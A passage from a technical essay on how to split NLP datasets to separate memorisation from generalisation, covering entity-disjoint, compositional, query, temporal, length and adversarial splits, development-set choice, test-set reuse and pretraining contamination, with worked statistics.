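The raters also judged human-written references, which fell from 96.5% to 91.4%. The model's drop of 4.5 points is no larger than the drop for people, who had no training set to memorise, so the ratings are no evidence that unfamiliar headers made the model less truthful. The model did leave out more. Its sentences covered 92.1% of the highlighted cells on the overlap slice and 86.4% on the other, while the references' coverage hardly changed. Omissions may explain part of the 18-point gap in BLEU, but probably not all of it.

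The filter makes the slices differ in more than overlap. Because it keeps common headers, the overlap slice contains common kinds of table, while the other slice contains rare ones. Rare tables may be harder to describe and may leave more room for disagreement about wording. The filter also does not account for names or facts, so a sprinter whose competition table is in the training set can appear in the test set in a table with unusual headers.

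### What still gets through

A program that compares names as strings will miss aliases. Suppose that input E said "USA" instead of "United States". D and E would no longer share an object, and the entity-disjoint split would produce three groups instead of two, with the same country in different sets. WebNLG's texts do use both "USA" and "the United States of America" for one entity. Gupta and colleagues found that "Washington" and "George Washington" had separate entries in the resource they used, although both can mean the same president. Matching by name can also merge different entities. Their data contain a poet and a physicist who were both called William Gilbert, and the program would treat them as one person.

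Database identifiers avoid many of these errors. According to GEM's notes on WebNLG, the original triples link to DBpedia, while a modified version has more consistent wording for people to read and models to train on. The original triples are better for grouping, even if the model receives only the modified version.

The same fact can also appear on both sides of a split in reversed form. A database may list the United States as a person's nationality and also list that person among the people of that nationality. The two triples state the same fact, but they differ as strings because they have different subjects. FB15k, a benchmark for predicting missing facts in the database Freebase, had this problem on a large scale. Each test question gives one entity and a relation, and the model has to rank candidates for the other entity. Toutanova and Chen (2015), in *Observed versus latent features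 for knowledge base and text inference*, showed how little a model had to learn to do well on FB15k, and built the repaired version now known as FB15k-237.

For 80.9% of FB15k's test triples, the training set contained a direct link between the same two entities. Toutanova and Chen built a simple model that used only these links. They measured its mean reciprocal rank, which averages 1 for a correct answer ranked first, 1/2 for one ranked second, and so on, and multiplied the result by 100. The model scored 77.9, compared with 55.5 for DistMult, which learns a vector for every entity and relation.

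Their repair removed relations that nearly duplicated or reversed others. It reduced the number of relations from 1,345 to 237 and the training triples from 483,142 to 272,115, and left no test pair with a direct link in the training data. The leak had put the model that looked up links ahead of the models that learned vectors, but on the repaired data the models that learned vectors did substantially better.

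The rule Shimorina and Gardent used for WebNLG allows this leak, because the training set can still connect the same two entities by another relation. A subject-disjoint split also allows it, because reversing a fact changes its subject. An entity-disjoint split prevents it. A less demanding fix is to treat any two inputs that link the same pair of entities, in either direction, as sharing a fact. Merging relations that mean the same thing also helps, and Castro Ferreira and colleagues did some of this for the 2020 version of WebNLG.

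Single words can leak from the training set into the test set even when every combination is new. If the training set has many correct pairs that end in "animal", a classifier can learn to accept any pair ending in "animal", whatever the first word is. Levy and colleagues called this lexical memorisation. On a random split of BLESS, a dataset of 14,547 word pairs, a classifier given only the second word had an F1 score of 0.96 (F1 combines precision and recall, and 1 is perfect). Adding information about the contexts in which the words occur did not improve the score. When the training and test sets had no words in common, the best score fell to 0.67.

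The stricter split stopped the classifiers from memorising words, but they still learned a shortcut: which words tend to name categories. This carried over to new words. A classifier given only the second word still scored 0.64 on BLESS. Levy and colleagues then made false pairs by recombining words from correct ones, such as "banana" with "animal". Across their datasets and settings, the classifiers labelled these false pairs as correct almost as often as the correct ones.

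The subject-disjoint split of the six inputs allows the same shortcut. D can be in the training set and E in the test set, so a model can learn to write "American" whenever the relation is "nationality". It would be right about Shepard, whose name was not in the training set, without using the object of the triple. If nearly everyone in the test set is American, this model will score almost as well as one that uses the whole input.

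## Splitting by structure, by date or by difficulty

Besides facts, entities and topics, a dataset's creator can hold out new combinations of familiar parts, later time periods, or the items that look hardest.

### What changes between the sets

Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues (2022), in *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP*, classified 619 experiments from 449 papers using a scheme known as the GenBench taxonomy. It describes an experiment by its motivation, the type of generalisation it tests, the kind of shift between the datasets, the source of that shift, and the stage of training or testing at which it occurs. The kind of shift matters most for judging whether a test is fair. For inputs $x$ and outputs $y$,

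$$p(x,y) = p(x)\,p(y \mid x).$$

In a covariate shift, $p(x)$ changes, so the test set has different inputs, but the right output for each input stays the same. In a label shift, $p(y \mid x)$ changes. For example, "it doesn't run" is a complaint in a software review and praise in a mascara review. In a full shift, both change. Hupkes and colleagues point out that if the same input has contradictory labels in training and test, it is unclear what would count as good generalisation. They use the term "assumed shift" when researchers neither check that the data differ as intended nor cite earlier work that did.

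The source of the shift determines how much control the researcher has. Someone who generates all the data can choose exactly how the training and test sets differ, while someone who uses two existing collections has to accept the differences between them. Splitting one natural dataset by length or date gives an intermediate amount of control.

Researchers usually intend the splits in this section as covariate shifts, but some of them also change the right answer or leave it open.

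### New combinations of known parts

Anyone who understands "Who directed Inception?" and "Did Christopher Nolan produce Goldfinger?" can also understand "Did Christopher Nolan direct Goldfinger?" This ability to handle new combinations of known parts is called compositional generalisation. *Measuring Compositional Generalization* (Keysers, Schärli et al., 2019) introduces a way to split data to test it. The method aims to keep the basic elements, called atoms, about equally common in the training and test sets, while making the ways of combining them, called compounds, differ as much as possible.

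They built the CFQ dataset for this purpose. The task is to translate English questions into queries for the Freebase database. A program generated the 239,357 questions from 443 rules. The rules are the atoms, and groups of rules applied together are the compounds.

Let $p_k$ be the share of element $k$ in the training set and $q_k$ its share in the test set. The similarity of the two distributions is

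$$C_\alpha = \sum_k p_k^{\alpha}\, q_k^{1-\alpha},$$

which is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they have nothing in common. Atom divergence is $1 - C_{0.5}$, computed over atoms, and compound divergence is $1 - C_{0.1}$, computed over compounds.

With an exponent of 0.1, the compound divergence depends more on whether a compound occurs in the training set at all than on how often it occurs. Suppose the test set contains two compounds in equal shares. If the training set has only the first, the divergence is $1 - 0.5^{0.9} = 0.46$. If the second compound makes up 1% of the training set, the divergence falls to 0.13. With an exponent of 0.5, the same change would lower it from 0.29 to 0.23.

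To make a split, a program starts with two empty sets and adds one item at a time, choosing the item that keeps atom divergence and compound divergence closest to their targets. It sometimes removes an item to avoid getting stuck. Keysers and colleagues kept atom divergence at or below 0.02 and reached a compound divergence of about 0.7. Simpler methods produced much lower compound divergence. For example, keeping questions with the same query pattern in the same set gave only 0.008.

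Three neural networks, including a Transformer (the architecture behind today's language models), got between 97% and 99% of queries exactly right on a random split, but between 15% and 19% on the splits with maximum compound divergence. Memorised facts about entities can't explain the drop, because placeholders replaced all the names. The most common error was leaving out part of the question. Compound divergence predicted accuracy much better than the difference in length between training and test items did.

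Newer models have passed those scores. In *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization*, Fu and Liu (2026) fine-tuned two models from 2024, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, and measured average accuracies of 81% and 79% on the same kind of split. Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct complete outputs raised these to up to 84% and 81%. Both models had already learned from large amounts of web text, so they have seen compounds that are not in the CFQ training set.

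A high score on such a split supports the claim that a model can recombine what it has learned. A low score is harder to interpret, because the training data may not determine the right answer. In SCAN, a dataset that pairs commands with sequences of actions, "walk and jump twice" means WALK JUMP JUMP. Suppose the training set contained "jump twice" and "walk and jump", but no command with both "and" and "twice". WALK JUMP WALK JUMP would then fit the training data equally well, so giving that answer would not show that a model was unable to recombine what it had learned.

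The training data can also have too few examples of the kind of word or phrase being tested. *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally* (2026) argues that COGS, a benchmark for translating sentences into logical formulas, gave a misleading picture of Transformers because its training data had unnaturally little variety in noun phrases. It also cites work from 2022 in which adding more verbs to SCAN brought Transformers close to perfect accuracy on a split they were known to fail. Benchmarks meant to measure compositional generalisation have also ranked the same models differently, so a result on one is weak evidence about the ability in general.

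### New questions or new queries

In text-to-SQL, a model turns an English question into a database query written in SQL. The usual split puts each question-query pair in either the training set or the test set. But "What states border Texas?" and "What states border Massachusetts?" have the same query apart from the name, so a model trained on one can answer the other by changing the name.

In *Improving Text-to-SQL Evaluation Methodology*, Finegan-Dollak, Kummerfeld and colleagues (2018) called dividing examples by question a question split, and proposed a query split as well. They replaced the names in each query with variables, then assigned all questions whose queries now matched to the same set. They also built a baseline that picks a query from the training set and fills in names from the question. It can't write a new query, so it must score zero on the query split.

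| Dataset | Questions | Distinct queries | Baseline: question split | Copying model: question split | Copying model: query split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advising (university courses) | 4,570 | 211 | 80% | 70% | 0% |
| ATIS (flights) | 5,280 | 947 | 46% | 51% | 32% |
| GeoQuery (US geography) | 877 | 246 | 57% | 71% | 20% |
| Academic (publications) | 196 | 185 | 0% | 81% | 74% |

The copying model, an encoder-decoder with a copy mechanism, did worse on the Advising dataset than a baseline that only reuses queries from its training data. The Academic dataset has almost as many queries as questions, so the two splits are nearly the same and the score hardly changes between them.

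The question split tests whether a system can handle new wordings of known requests, which is enough if the dataset covers everything users will ask. The query split tests whether it can handle new requests to a database it saw in training. *Recent Advances in Text-to-SQL* (2022) describes a database split, in which the test databases don't appear in training.

A query split can still put two queries with the same structure in different sets if they name different columns. *Confidence Estimation for Error Detection in Text-to-SQL Systems* (2025) therefore masks table and column names as well as values, leaving templates such as `SELECT ATTRIBUTE FROM TABLE WHERE ATTRIBUTE = NUMERIC`.

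Exact matching can make a query split unfair, because SQL often allows several correct queries for one question. When asked which state bordering Pennsylvania has the largest population, the copying model wrote a query that found the maximum population and then selected the state that had it. The reference query sorted the states and took the first, so the scoring program marked the model's query wrong. A model can learn which form the dataset uses from the training data of a question split, but may not be able to do so on a query split.

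### New combinations of facts

In *Improving Compositional Generalization with Self-Training for Data-to-Text Generation* (2021), Mehta, Rao and colleagues fine-tuned T5, a pretrained model, to write a weather assistant's replies. Each input is a tree, for example a recommendation about a jacket justified by a statement about the temperature. The training data covered 1,000 tree structures, which together contained every type of element. They then measured how often the output's structure exactly matched the input's. The smallest T5 scored 99.5% on familiar structures and 64.0% on new ones, and a version ten times larger scored 99.4% and 58.5%. The two figures for each model come from different test items, so the new structures may also have been harder in other ways.

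*SPOR* (Xu and Wang, 2024) avoided this problem by using one test set with two training sets. Both training sets contain every fact in the test set, with the same total number of occurrences and nearly the same distribution. In one, no two of these facts appear in the same input, while in the other, made from WebNLG, 1,969 pairs do. Any difference in score should therefore come mainly from whether the model saw facts together in training.

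The difference was small. When six pretrained models had not seen the facts together in training, they lost between 0.1 and 1.0 points on WebNLG and between 0.9 and 3.6 on E2E. The scores use PARENT, which compares an output with both the input and the references on a scale of 0 to 100. PARENT gives partial credit, but the measure Mehta and colleagues used does not, so the sizes of the drops aren't comparable. The training set without combinations was also somewhat larger, which may have hidden part of the loss.

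This test doesn't measure whether a system is reciting facts, since the training data contain all of them. Measuring that requires a triple-disjoint split. A system can also avoid combining facts in a new way. *Compositional Generalization for Data-to-Text Generation* (2023) describes one that breaks an unfamiliar set of relations into smaller, familiar groups, writes about each group, and joins the results. This is a sensible way to produce correct text, but a high score wouldn't show that the system could express all the facts together in one sentence.

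### Earlier and later text

A split by date trains a model on earlier material and tests it on later material. It supports claims about how well a model trained today will do on next year's text, which matters to most users.

Comparing scores on old and new test sets would be misleading, since one period's articles may be longer or harder. In *Mind the Gap*, Lazaridou, Kuncoro and colleagues (2021) therefore tested two language models on the same documents from 2018 and 2019. One was trained only on text up to September 2017, and the other on the same amount of text, some of it from the test period. The first model's perplexity was 6% higher on one news collection, 16% higher on a larger one and 8% higher on scientific abstracts. The gap grew as the test documents became more recent, and a model with 60% more parameters became outdated just as quickly.

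Performance fell most on names and numbers. For words that were new or had become much more common, such as "Novichok", the outdated model's perplexity was 110, compared with 22 for all words. Perplexity was 695 the first time such a word appeared in a document but 76 the second time if the first was still in the model's memory, because the model could then copy the word.

A date split should therefore matter less when the input contains the answer. Lazaridou and colleagues tested this by giving models news articles from 2009 and asking questions about them. A model trained on text up to the end of 2008 scored the same as one trained up to the end of 2009. But when they asked who held various government posts in 2019 and provided no text, accuracy was lower the earlier a model's training data ended. These questions are a fair test of how quickly a model's knowledge becomes outdated, but not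 of generalisation, because nothing in text from 2012 determines who will take office in 2018.

News summarisation falls in between, because the article supplies the facts but not the house style. Søgaard and colleagues trained the same headline generator on articles from different periods and tested it on articles from 2004. They scored the headlines with ROUGE-2, which counts the two-word sequences shared with the reference.

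| Training data | ROUGE-2 |
|---|---|
| None (first sentence of the article returned unchanged) | 0.110 |
| 1994–1998 | 0.161 |
| 1999–2003 | 0.208 |
| A random half of 1994–2003 | 0.205 |

Moving the training data five years further back removed about half of the model's advantage over copying. One reason was that headlines had increasingly switched from "U.S." to "US", and the model trained on older headlines used the new form less often. In GenBench's terms, this is partly a label shift, since the same article would have had a different reference headline in 1995. A model can't learn a convention from text written before it was common, and using "U.S." lowers a summary's score without making the summary worse.

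Old facts also recur in new text. A journalist writing about spaceflight in 2019 may mention that Alan Shepard was the first American in space, which newspapers reported in 1961. In the larger news collection, about 73% of the distinct words in each test month had already occurred in the training period. News agencies also reuse background paragraphs, so a date split still needs a search for duplicates. To test new facts or people, the dataset's creator has to check when they first appeared in the data, or combine the date split with an entity-disjoint one. A date split also only separates training from test data if the model wasn't pretrained on text from after the split date.

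### Longer items

Length is the easiest measure of difficulty to apply. Søgaard and colleagues tested models on roughly the longest tenth of the sentences and trained them on the rest. With this split, the headline generation model's improvement over copying the input fell to 0.062, slightly below its result on headlines from a later year. In two classification tasks, however, the models did better on the long texts than on random ones, perhaps because longer texts contain more clues.

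A length split tests whether a model can handle longer items than it trained on. Xu and Wang did this for data-to-text generation by limiting training inputs to three, four or five facts and testing on larger ones. As a control, they trained the same models on data that had a similar mix of facts but included larger inputs. On WebNLG, the limit lowered GPT-2-large's score by up to 3.7 points, but never lowered the 11-billion-parameter T5's score by more than 0.3.

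In SCAN's length split, training sequences have at most 22 actions and test sequences have more. Some models still score poorly on it. Those that Fu and Liu tested scored between 12% and 23%, compared with around 80% on CFQ. A model could learn that output always ends by the 22nd action, because every training example fits that rule. The low scores show that these models didn't extrapolate to longer outputs, but the models may still have understood the commands.

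### Items as unlike training as possible

An adversarial split makes the test set as different from the training set as possible. Søgaard and colleagues measured the difference with the Wasserstein distance, which is roughly how far the items of one set would have to move to match the other. Finding the split with the greatest distance would take too much computation, so they picked a random item, put its nearest neighbours in the test set, and trained on everything else.

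These splits were usually harder than random ones, but in four of the seven tasks, models did even worse on new samples. On average, adversarial splits still predicted the scores on new samples most closely, followed by length splits and then random splits. Adversarial splits are therefore a reasonable substitute when new data can't be collected.

*Splytters* (Larson and Shah, 2026) introduces a library with 31 ways to split a dataset. On five text classification tasks, the adversarial methods lowered accuracy by up to 36 points compared with a random split. But making the test set different from the training set doesn't always make it harder. For SST-2, a set of film reviews, one method put mostly short sentences in the training set and long ones in the test set. A classifier could tell the two sets apart almost perfectly, yet accuracy on the reviews didn't fall, because the model handled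 short and long sentences about equally well.

Other splitting methods can make the training set misleading. Larson and Shah tested one that groups similar texts and fills the test set first with those whose label differs from the most common label in their group. This removes from the training set the examples that could have taught the model not to judge a text by its group. Accuracy on the news dataset AG News fell by 33 points, from 89.5% on a random split. The result shows how the model behaves when a shortcut works almost perfectly in training, but it doesn't show that the model can't generalise to unusual news articles.

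Unusual items may also come from dialects or groups of people that are rare in the dataset, and an adversarial split leaves even fewer of them for training. Which items count as unusual depends on the embedding, so changing the embedding can change the split. With 31 methods to choose from, a researcher can also easily find a split that makes a competitor's model look bad. Larson and Shah recommend always reporting the random-split score alongside the adversarial one, with the splitting method, its settings and the random seeds.

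## Choosing the development set and reading a drop in score

A strict test set helps little if researchers have already chosen a model that memorises. If the development set shares its facts with the training set, the version of the model that best recites those facts will get the highest development score. Anyone tuning dropout on WebSplit's original development set, for example, may well have chosen the version that memorised better, believing it was better at splitting sentences.

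### Like training, like test, or both

COGS, the benchmark for translating sentences into logical formulas, has a test set of new combinations but a development set that resembles the training set. Its creators trained a Transformer with early stopping, which ends training once the development score stops improving, and it scored 35% on the test set. In *The Devil is in the Detail*, Csordás, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021) raised the score to 65% just by turning off early stopping. They also compared three ways of scaling the vectors that represent words and their positions. All three scored 100% on the development set but 62%, 78% and 80% on the test set, so the development set gave no reason to prefer any of them.

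A development set doesn't have to be as hard as the test set. *A Generalisation Signal Need Not Be a Model-Selection Signal* (2026) argues that choosing by development score works as long as the models rank in roughly the same order on the data they will eventually be used on. Sometimes they do. In *Medical Image Segmentation* (2026), the setting that did best on familiar kinds of image was also the best of the four settings when averaged over three test sets of polyp images, scoring 0.757 on a scale from 0 to 1, against 0.744 for the runner-up. In five of six searches, though, the setting that did best on familiar kinds of image was not the best on at least one unfamiliar test set. In *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization*, Camposampiero, Barbiero and colleagues (2025) trained more than 5,000 vision models and tested them on new combinations of attributes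 such as shape and colour. They found that selection measures designed for new combinations were no better than holding out a tenth of the training data.

The choice of development set matters more in text generation when the dataset recombines a small stock of facts, because reciting memorised facts raises the score only on inputs that contain them. It is safer to build the development set by the same rule as the test set. If the test set is entity-disjoint, the development set needs entities that appear in neither the training set nor the test set. If it shared entities with the test set, tuning would fit the model to the entities it will be tested on.

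The usual objection to tuning on data unlike the training data is that people who deploy a model don't have examples of what is coming. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026) therefore tunes every method only on data like the training data, and *HAROOD* (2025), a benchmark for recognising human activities from sensor readings, mostly does the same. Whether this is right for text generation depends on the claim being tested. A newspaper knows it will have to write about new politicians, so it can keep some politicians out of the training data and tune on them. But if the claim is that a model can handle novelty nobody planned for, tuning on that kind of novelty undermines the claim.

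Csordás and colleagues ask benchmark creators for development and test sets of both kinds, with the stricter test set harder than its development set. For WebNLG, a second development set with new facts would have shown early on that copying alone was weak. Researchers should decide beforehand which development set they will base their choice on, since otherwise they have two chances to find a good score, and they should apply the same rule to every model they compare. The paper on engineering regression cites Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, who found that carefully tuned ordinary training matched most of the specialised methods for handling new domains when the selection rule was consistent.

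### Wearing out a test set

Neural networks usually go through the training data several times, and researchers keep the version from the pass with the best development score. This makes the development set part of training, so its scores are too optimistic for comparing finished models. According to *We Need to Talk About train-dev-test Splits* (van der Goot, 2021), researchers have responded by comparing more models on the test set. In a sample of papers from a leading conference in 2010, half had scored fewer than four new models on the test data, compared with only a quarter in a sample from 2020.

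Van der Goot proposes a fourth set, the tuning set, for choosing the best training epoch. Researchers can then use the development set to compare models and study their errors, and the test set only to confirm the result. For the final run, they can add the tuning set to the training set and use the development set to choose the epoch.

In an experiment with two grammatical parsers on nine datasets, adding a tuning set made no significant difference to the test scores. Van der Goot later repeated this with at most 2,000 training sentences and again reported no significant difference, although one parser scored 73.2 on Chinese without a tuning set and 82.5 with one, which is hard to reconcile with that finding. The reason to use a tuning set is that it makes comparisons during development cleaner, since there is little sign that it improves the final model.

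A test set becomes less reliable the more often it is used to compare models, because each comparison is another chance for a model to score well by luck. Suppose a model is right on 80% of 1,000 independent test items. The standard error of its score is $\sqrt{0.8 \times 0.2/1000}$, or 1.3 percentage points. If ten versions are equally good and their errors are unrelated, the top scorer will exceed its true accuracy by about 2 points on average. With a hundred versions, the gap is about 3 points. Real versions of a model tend to fail on the same items, which makes the gap smaller.

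Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, trained 36,000 models on five classification benchmarks to measure the gain from tuning on the test set. Choosing among 30 settings by test score instead of development score raised the average test score by 0.1 to 2.8 points, depending on the model and the benchmark. A model tuned this way often overtook rivals tuned on the development set, but when every model was tuned on the test set, the rankings hardly changed and the same model came first on all five benchmarks.

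This is less reassuring for strict splits, because the development and test sets in those experiments came from the same distribution, so tuning on the test set could only exploit luck. With COGS, the test scores also show which versions of a model can handle new combinations, which the development scores don't. Csordás and colleagues had no other guide, so they looked at the test scores, and their best model reached 81%. Anyone comparing a new model with theirs has to allow for their use of those scores.

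### Three reasons for a lower score

Suppose a model scores 60 on a random split and 36 on a triple-disjoint one. The 24 points are not a measure of memorisation, because at least three things may have changed:

- The model can no longer recite facts that the training and test sets used to share.
- The new test inputs may be harder, for instance because they are longer or because their references are harder to match.
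- The new training set may teach less, because it is smaller or less varied or lacks some of the relations.

ToTTo's human-written references also got lower ratings on tables with unfamiliar headers, which suggests those inputs were harder for everyone. A stricter split can also make the test easier to score well on. In Shimorina and Gardent's experiments, the delexicalised model's BLEU score on E2E was five points higher on the stricter split. But on the 40 inputs in both test sets, a judge marked 96.2% of the attributes correct with the original training set and 95.7% with the new one. The extra BLEU points probably came from the other test inputs and their references.

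To isolate the effect of overlap, researchers can keep the test inputs fixed and change only the training set. In this invented example, every model is tested on the same 500 inputs:

| Training set | Score |
|---|---|
| All 10,000 inputs | 60 |
| Without the 3,000 that share a fact with the test inputs | 42 |
| Without 3,000 that share no fact with them | 55 |

Removing 3,000 unrelated inputs lowers the score by 5 points, so about 13 of the 18 points lost in the second row are due to the overlap. If the model in the second row scores 36 on the triple-disjoint split's own test set, the other 6 points come from harder inputs.

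The unrelated inputs should resemble the overlapping ones in topic, relations and number of triples, or the third row will measure the loss of something else. Training each model several times with different random seeds also helps, because two runs on the same data can easily differ by a point. Even then, the 13 points may come from losing both facts and familiar names. A fourth training set can separate the two effects by leaving out the tested facts but keeping other facts about the same entities.

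Shimorina and Gardent's human evaluation on WebNLG comes fairly close to this design. For both splits, the judge assessed outputs for the same 44 inputs, chosen from 153 shared ones to cover different sizes and categories. The training sets were also almost the same size (12,876 and 12,895 inputs), so a loss of training data can't explain why correctness fell on the stricter split. But they could still differ in their names and in how often they used each relation, so the fall can't be attributed to missing facts alone.

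The sample is also small. The 44 inputs contain about 90 triples, each with three parts to mark. For the delexicalised model, the share of correct parts fell by 14 points. If all the parts were independent, the standard error of that difference would be about 3.6 points, and the fall would clearly be real. If the parts of an input were always right or wrong together, the standard error would be about 9 points, and the fall could be chance. Using the same inputs for both models should reduce the standard error somewhat. The plain model's fall of 59 points would clearly be real in either case. Only one person judged the outputs, so we can't check how often another would have marked them differently. Shimorina and Gardent call the evaluation modest and argue that correctness can be judged more objectively than fluency.

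### A thousand outputs about a hundred entities

Chance partly determines which items end up in the test set, and Gorman and Bedrick (2019) showed in *We need to talk about standard splits* that this can affect rankings. They retrained six part-of-speech taggers, published between 2000 and 2018, on 20 random splits of the same newspaper text. On the standard split, which researchers had used for years, the Stanford tagger beat LAPOS by 97.35% to 97.22%, a statistically significant difference. On the random splits, the Stanford tagger was significantly better only once and scored worse twice. On a version of the text with more consistent labels, it was never significantly better and scored worse on 14 of the 20 splits.

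Gorman and Bedrick used a strict threshold for significance because they were running many tests, which explains some of the cases where a tagger's lead was not significant. Most of the other rankings were stable. The newest tagger, Flair, was significantly better than the runner-up on every random split of both versions.

Their splits shuffled single sentences, so sentences from one article could end up in both the training and test sets. Søgaard and colleagues replied with their paper on random splits, which recommended using several independent test sets instead. When new data are too expensive, a dataset's creator can repeat the random split but keep whole groups together, such as all the inputs about one astronaut. This shows how much the scores depend on the particular random split, without letting facts from the test set into the training set.

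Grouping has a cost in precision, because outputs about the same entity tend to succeed or fail together. A model that can't write "Lumezzane" will probably get every sentence about that football club wrong. Suppose there are $n$ outputs with $m$ for each entity, the variance of a single output's score is $\sigma^2$, and any two outputs about the same entity have correlation $\rho$. The variance of the average score is then

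$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\,\big(1 + (m-1)\rho\big).$$

With 1,000 outputs about 100 entities and a correlation of 0.3, the factor in brackets is $1 + 9 \times 0.3 = 3.7$. The outputs therefore carry as much information as about 270 independent ones ($1000/3.7$). If the model is right 80% of the time, the standard error is 2.4 points instead of 1.3, and the 95% interval extends nearly 5 points either side of the score instead of 2.5.

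Writing more inputs about the same hundred entities barely helps, because however many outputs there are, they can't provide more information than $100/0.3$, or 333, independent ones. Spreading the 1,000 outputs over 200 entities would provide as much information as 455 independent outputs. BLEU isn't an average over outputs, but a program can estimate its interval by drawing entities at random with replacement, keeping all the outputs for each entity it draws, and recomputing the score. The spread of the scores from a thousand repetitions gives the interval.

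### When memorising is useful

One objection to entity-disjoint splits is that real users often ask about entities the model saw in training, so a score on unseen entities understates how useful the model is. Elangovan and colleagues similarly argue that, with enough varied training data, it may not matter in practice whether a model memorises or generalises.

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, goes further and argues that a classifier can't reach the best possible accuracy without some memorisation. The definition compares a model trained on the whole training set $S$ with one trained on $S$ without example $i$:

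$$\text{mem}(i) = \Pr_{h \sim S}[h(x_i) = y_i] - \Pr_{h \sim S \setminus i}[h(x_i) = y_i].$$

The value is high if the model gets example $i$ right when trained on it but wrong when trained only on the rest of the data.

Feldman assumes that data contain a few common kinds of example and a long tail of rare ones, as photographs of birds do. Some kinds will occur exactly once among $n$ training examples. Storing the label of such an example helps with later ones if its kind makes up about $1/n$ of all data, but is useless if the kind is so rare that it never comes up again. Nobody can tell which is true from a single example, so a model that doesn't store such labels also loses the useful ones.

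Suppose there are $n = 50{,}000$ training examples drawn from 50,000 kinds, and the frequency of the $i$-th most common kind is proportional to $1/i$. About 17% of the examples are the only one of their kind, and failing to fit one of them adds at least $0.47/n$ to the error rate. With ten equally common classes, a model that stored none of these examples would guess a tenth of them correctly. This loss would put its error rate about 7 percentage points above the best possible rate of 15% ($0.17 \times 0.9 \times 0.47 \approx 0.07$).

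Some evidence from language tasks supports this. Zheng and Jiang (2022), in *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP*, removed the training examples that their classifiers had memorised most, and accuracy fell further than when they removed examples at random. The memorised examples were often unusual, such as negative film reviews full of praise. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that memorising rare examples can also help with new combinations. However, *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, points out that it is unclear how far the theory applies to typical datasets, and that memorising can do harm when many labels are wrong.

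Feldman's argument applies to things a model can't work out in any other way. If only one training text shows how English expresses the relation "backup pilot", a good data-to-text model should store that phrase, and an entity-disjoint split lets it use the phrase for new astronauts. But the input includes Alan Shepard's birthplace, so the argument doesn't justify reciting New Hampshire from memory, because a model can write a correct sentence without remembering it.

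Users differ in how many of their requests concern familiar entities, which is a good reason to report scores by slice. In the earlier example, model A scored 80 on overlapping items and 30 on the rest, while model B scored 65 and 50. A hotel chain for which 95% of requests concern familiar hotels can expect about 78 from A and 64 from B. A newspaper for which 10% of requests concern familiar entities can expect 35 from A and 52 from B. Neither could work this out from a single overall score, or from an entity-disjoint score alone.

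The development set should have a separate slice for new facts about entities in the training data, such as a hotel's changed prices or a football club's new manager. A model that recites its training data will fluently state the old facts.

Slices of equal size avoid the problem that Elangovan and colleagues had with their tiny top slice of gene-name sentences. When they divided the same sentences into four equal slices, the score rose steadily from 75.4 for the slice least similar to the training set to 85.9 for the most similar. If the overlap is tiny, reporting the score with and without the overlapping examples is enough. *Myovox* (2026), a paper on reading speech from the muscles of the face, does this for the six of its 400 test sentences that duplicate training text.

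### What a dataset paper should state

- The claim that the split is meant to support, such as "the model can write about people who are not in the training set".
- The unit that the sets may not share, whether the rule covers objects as well as subjects, and how the program matched names.
- The order in which the creators corrected, deduplicated, grouped and split the data.
- The number of inputs, texts and entities in each set, and how many test inputs the most common entities have.
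- The overlap that remains between each pair of sets, counted separately for inputs, triples, entities and relations.
- What each development set shares with the training and test sets, and which one decides between versions of a model.
- The scores of simple baselines, such as returning the input unchanged or copying the text of the nearest training item.
- The score and size of each slice, with an interval that treats entities rather than outputs as the independent units.
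- How much the scores vary when the groups are assigned again at random.
- For any drop that the paper attributes to memorisation, a comparison on fixed test inputs, with training sets of equal size.
- How many models the creators scored on the test set before publishing it.
- An identifier for every item in every set, so that other people can rebuild the split exactly.

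## What exposure during pretraining does to scores

A dataset's creator can report every item on that list without knowing what data a model was pretrained on. The creator controls only the data for fine-tuning, the further training that fits a model to one task. Most models are first pretrained on web text, which may contain the test references, the facts behind them or the whole test set. Researchers call this contamination, meaning that a model's training data includes test material or its equivalent. A strict split does not prevent it. An entity-disjoint split of WebNLG can keep an athlete out of the training set, but Wikipedia probably has an article about the athlete, which may be in the pretraining data.

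Parikh and colleagues made an early check on this with ToTTo, whose test sentences are edited from Wikipedia sentences. BERT is usually pretrained on Wikipedia and a collection of books, so they also pretrained a version on the books alone and fine-tuned both on ToTTo. The version pretrained with Wikipedia scored 44.0 BLEU, and the books-only version scored 43.9. On tables with unfamiliar headers, the scores were 35.1 and 34.8.

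This is less reassuring than it seems. Annotators deleted unsupported phrases from the Wikipedia sentences and reworded others, and the originals score only 43.2 BLEU against the final versions. A model that recited the originals word for word might therefore not have scored much above 44 either, even with ToTTo's three references per test table.

Human raters did find a difference. On tables with unfamiliar headers, they judged 74.2% of the books-only version's outputs to be faithful, but only 66.6% of those from the version pretrained on Wikipedia. That version may have been adding memorised facts, as the WebSplit models did with Alan Shepard, and these counted as unfaithful even when true. However, nobody traced the extra statements to their source.

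### Test translations in the training data

Measuring the effect of contamination requires two copies of a model that differ only in whether they saw the test material. Kocyigit, Briakou and colleagues (2025), in *Overestimation in LLM Evaluation*, trained such copies to measure the effect in machine translation. They pretrained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on 325 billion tokens, and removed the roughly 10% of test examples that already appeared in this text. They then resumed training from earlier checkpoints, with test examples from the 2023 edition of WMT, an annual translation competition, mixed into the data.

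When a sentence and its translation appeared together in the data, in the format of the test prompt, scores on the contaminated test sets rose by up to 30 BLEU points for the larger model and about 9 for the smaller one. Some of this could have been real improvement, because test examples are also good training material. Kocyigit and colleagues therefore tested the same models on the 2024 competition, which they had not added to the data. Scores rose by up to 26 points more on the contaminated sets than on the clean ones.

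Including only the source sentences or only their translations in the pretraining data brought small and inconsistent gains in scores. ToTTo resembles this unpaired case because BERT's pretraining data contained the test sentences in their original form, but never next to the highlighted cells. A web crawl that included the test data from WebNLG's Hugging Face copy, where each input appears next to its text, would be closer to the paired case.

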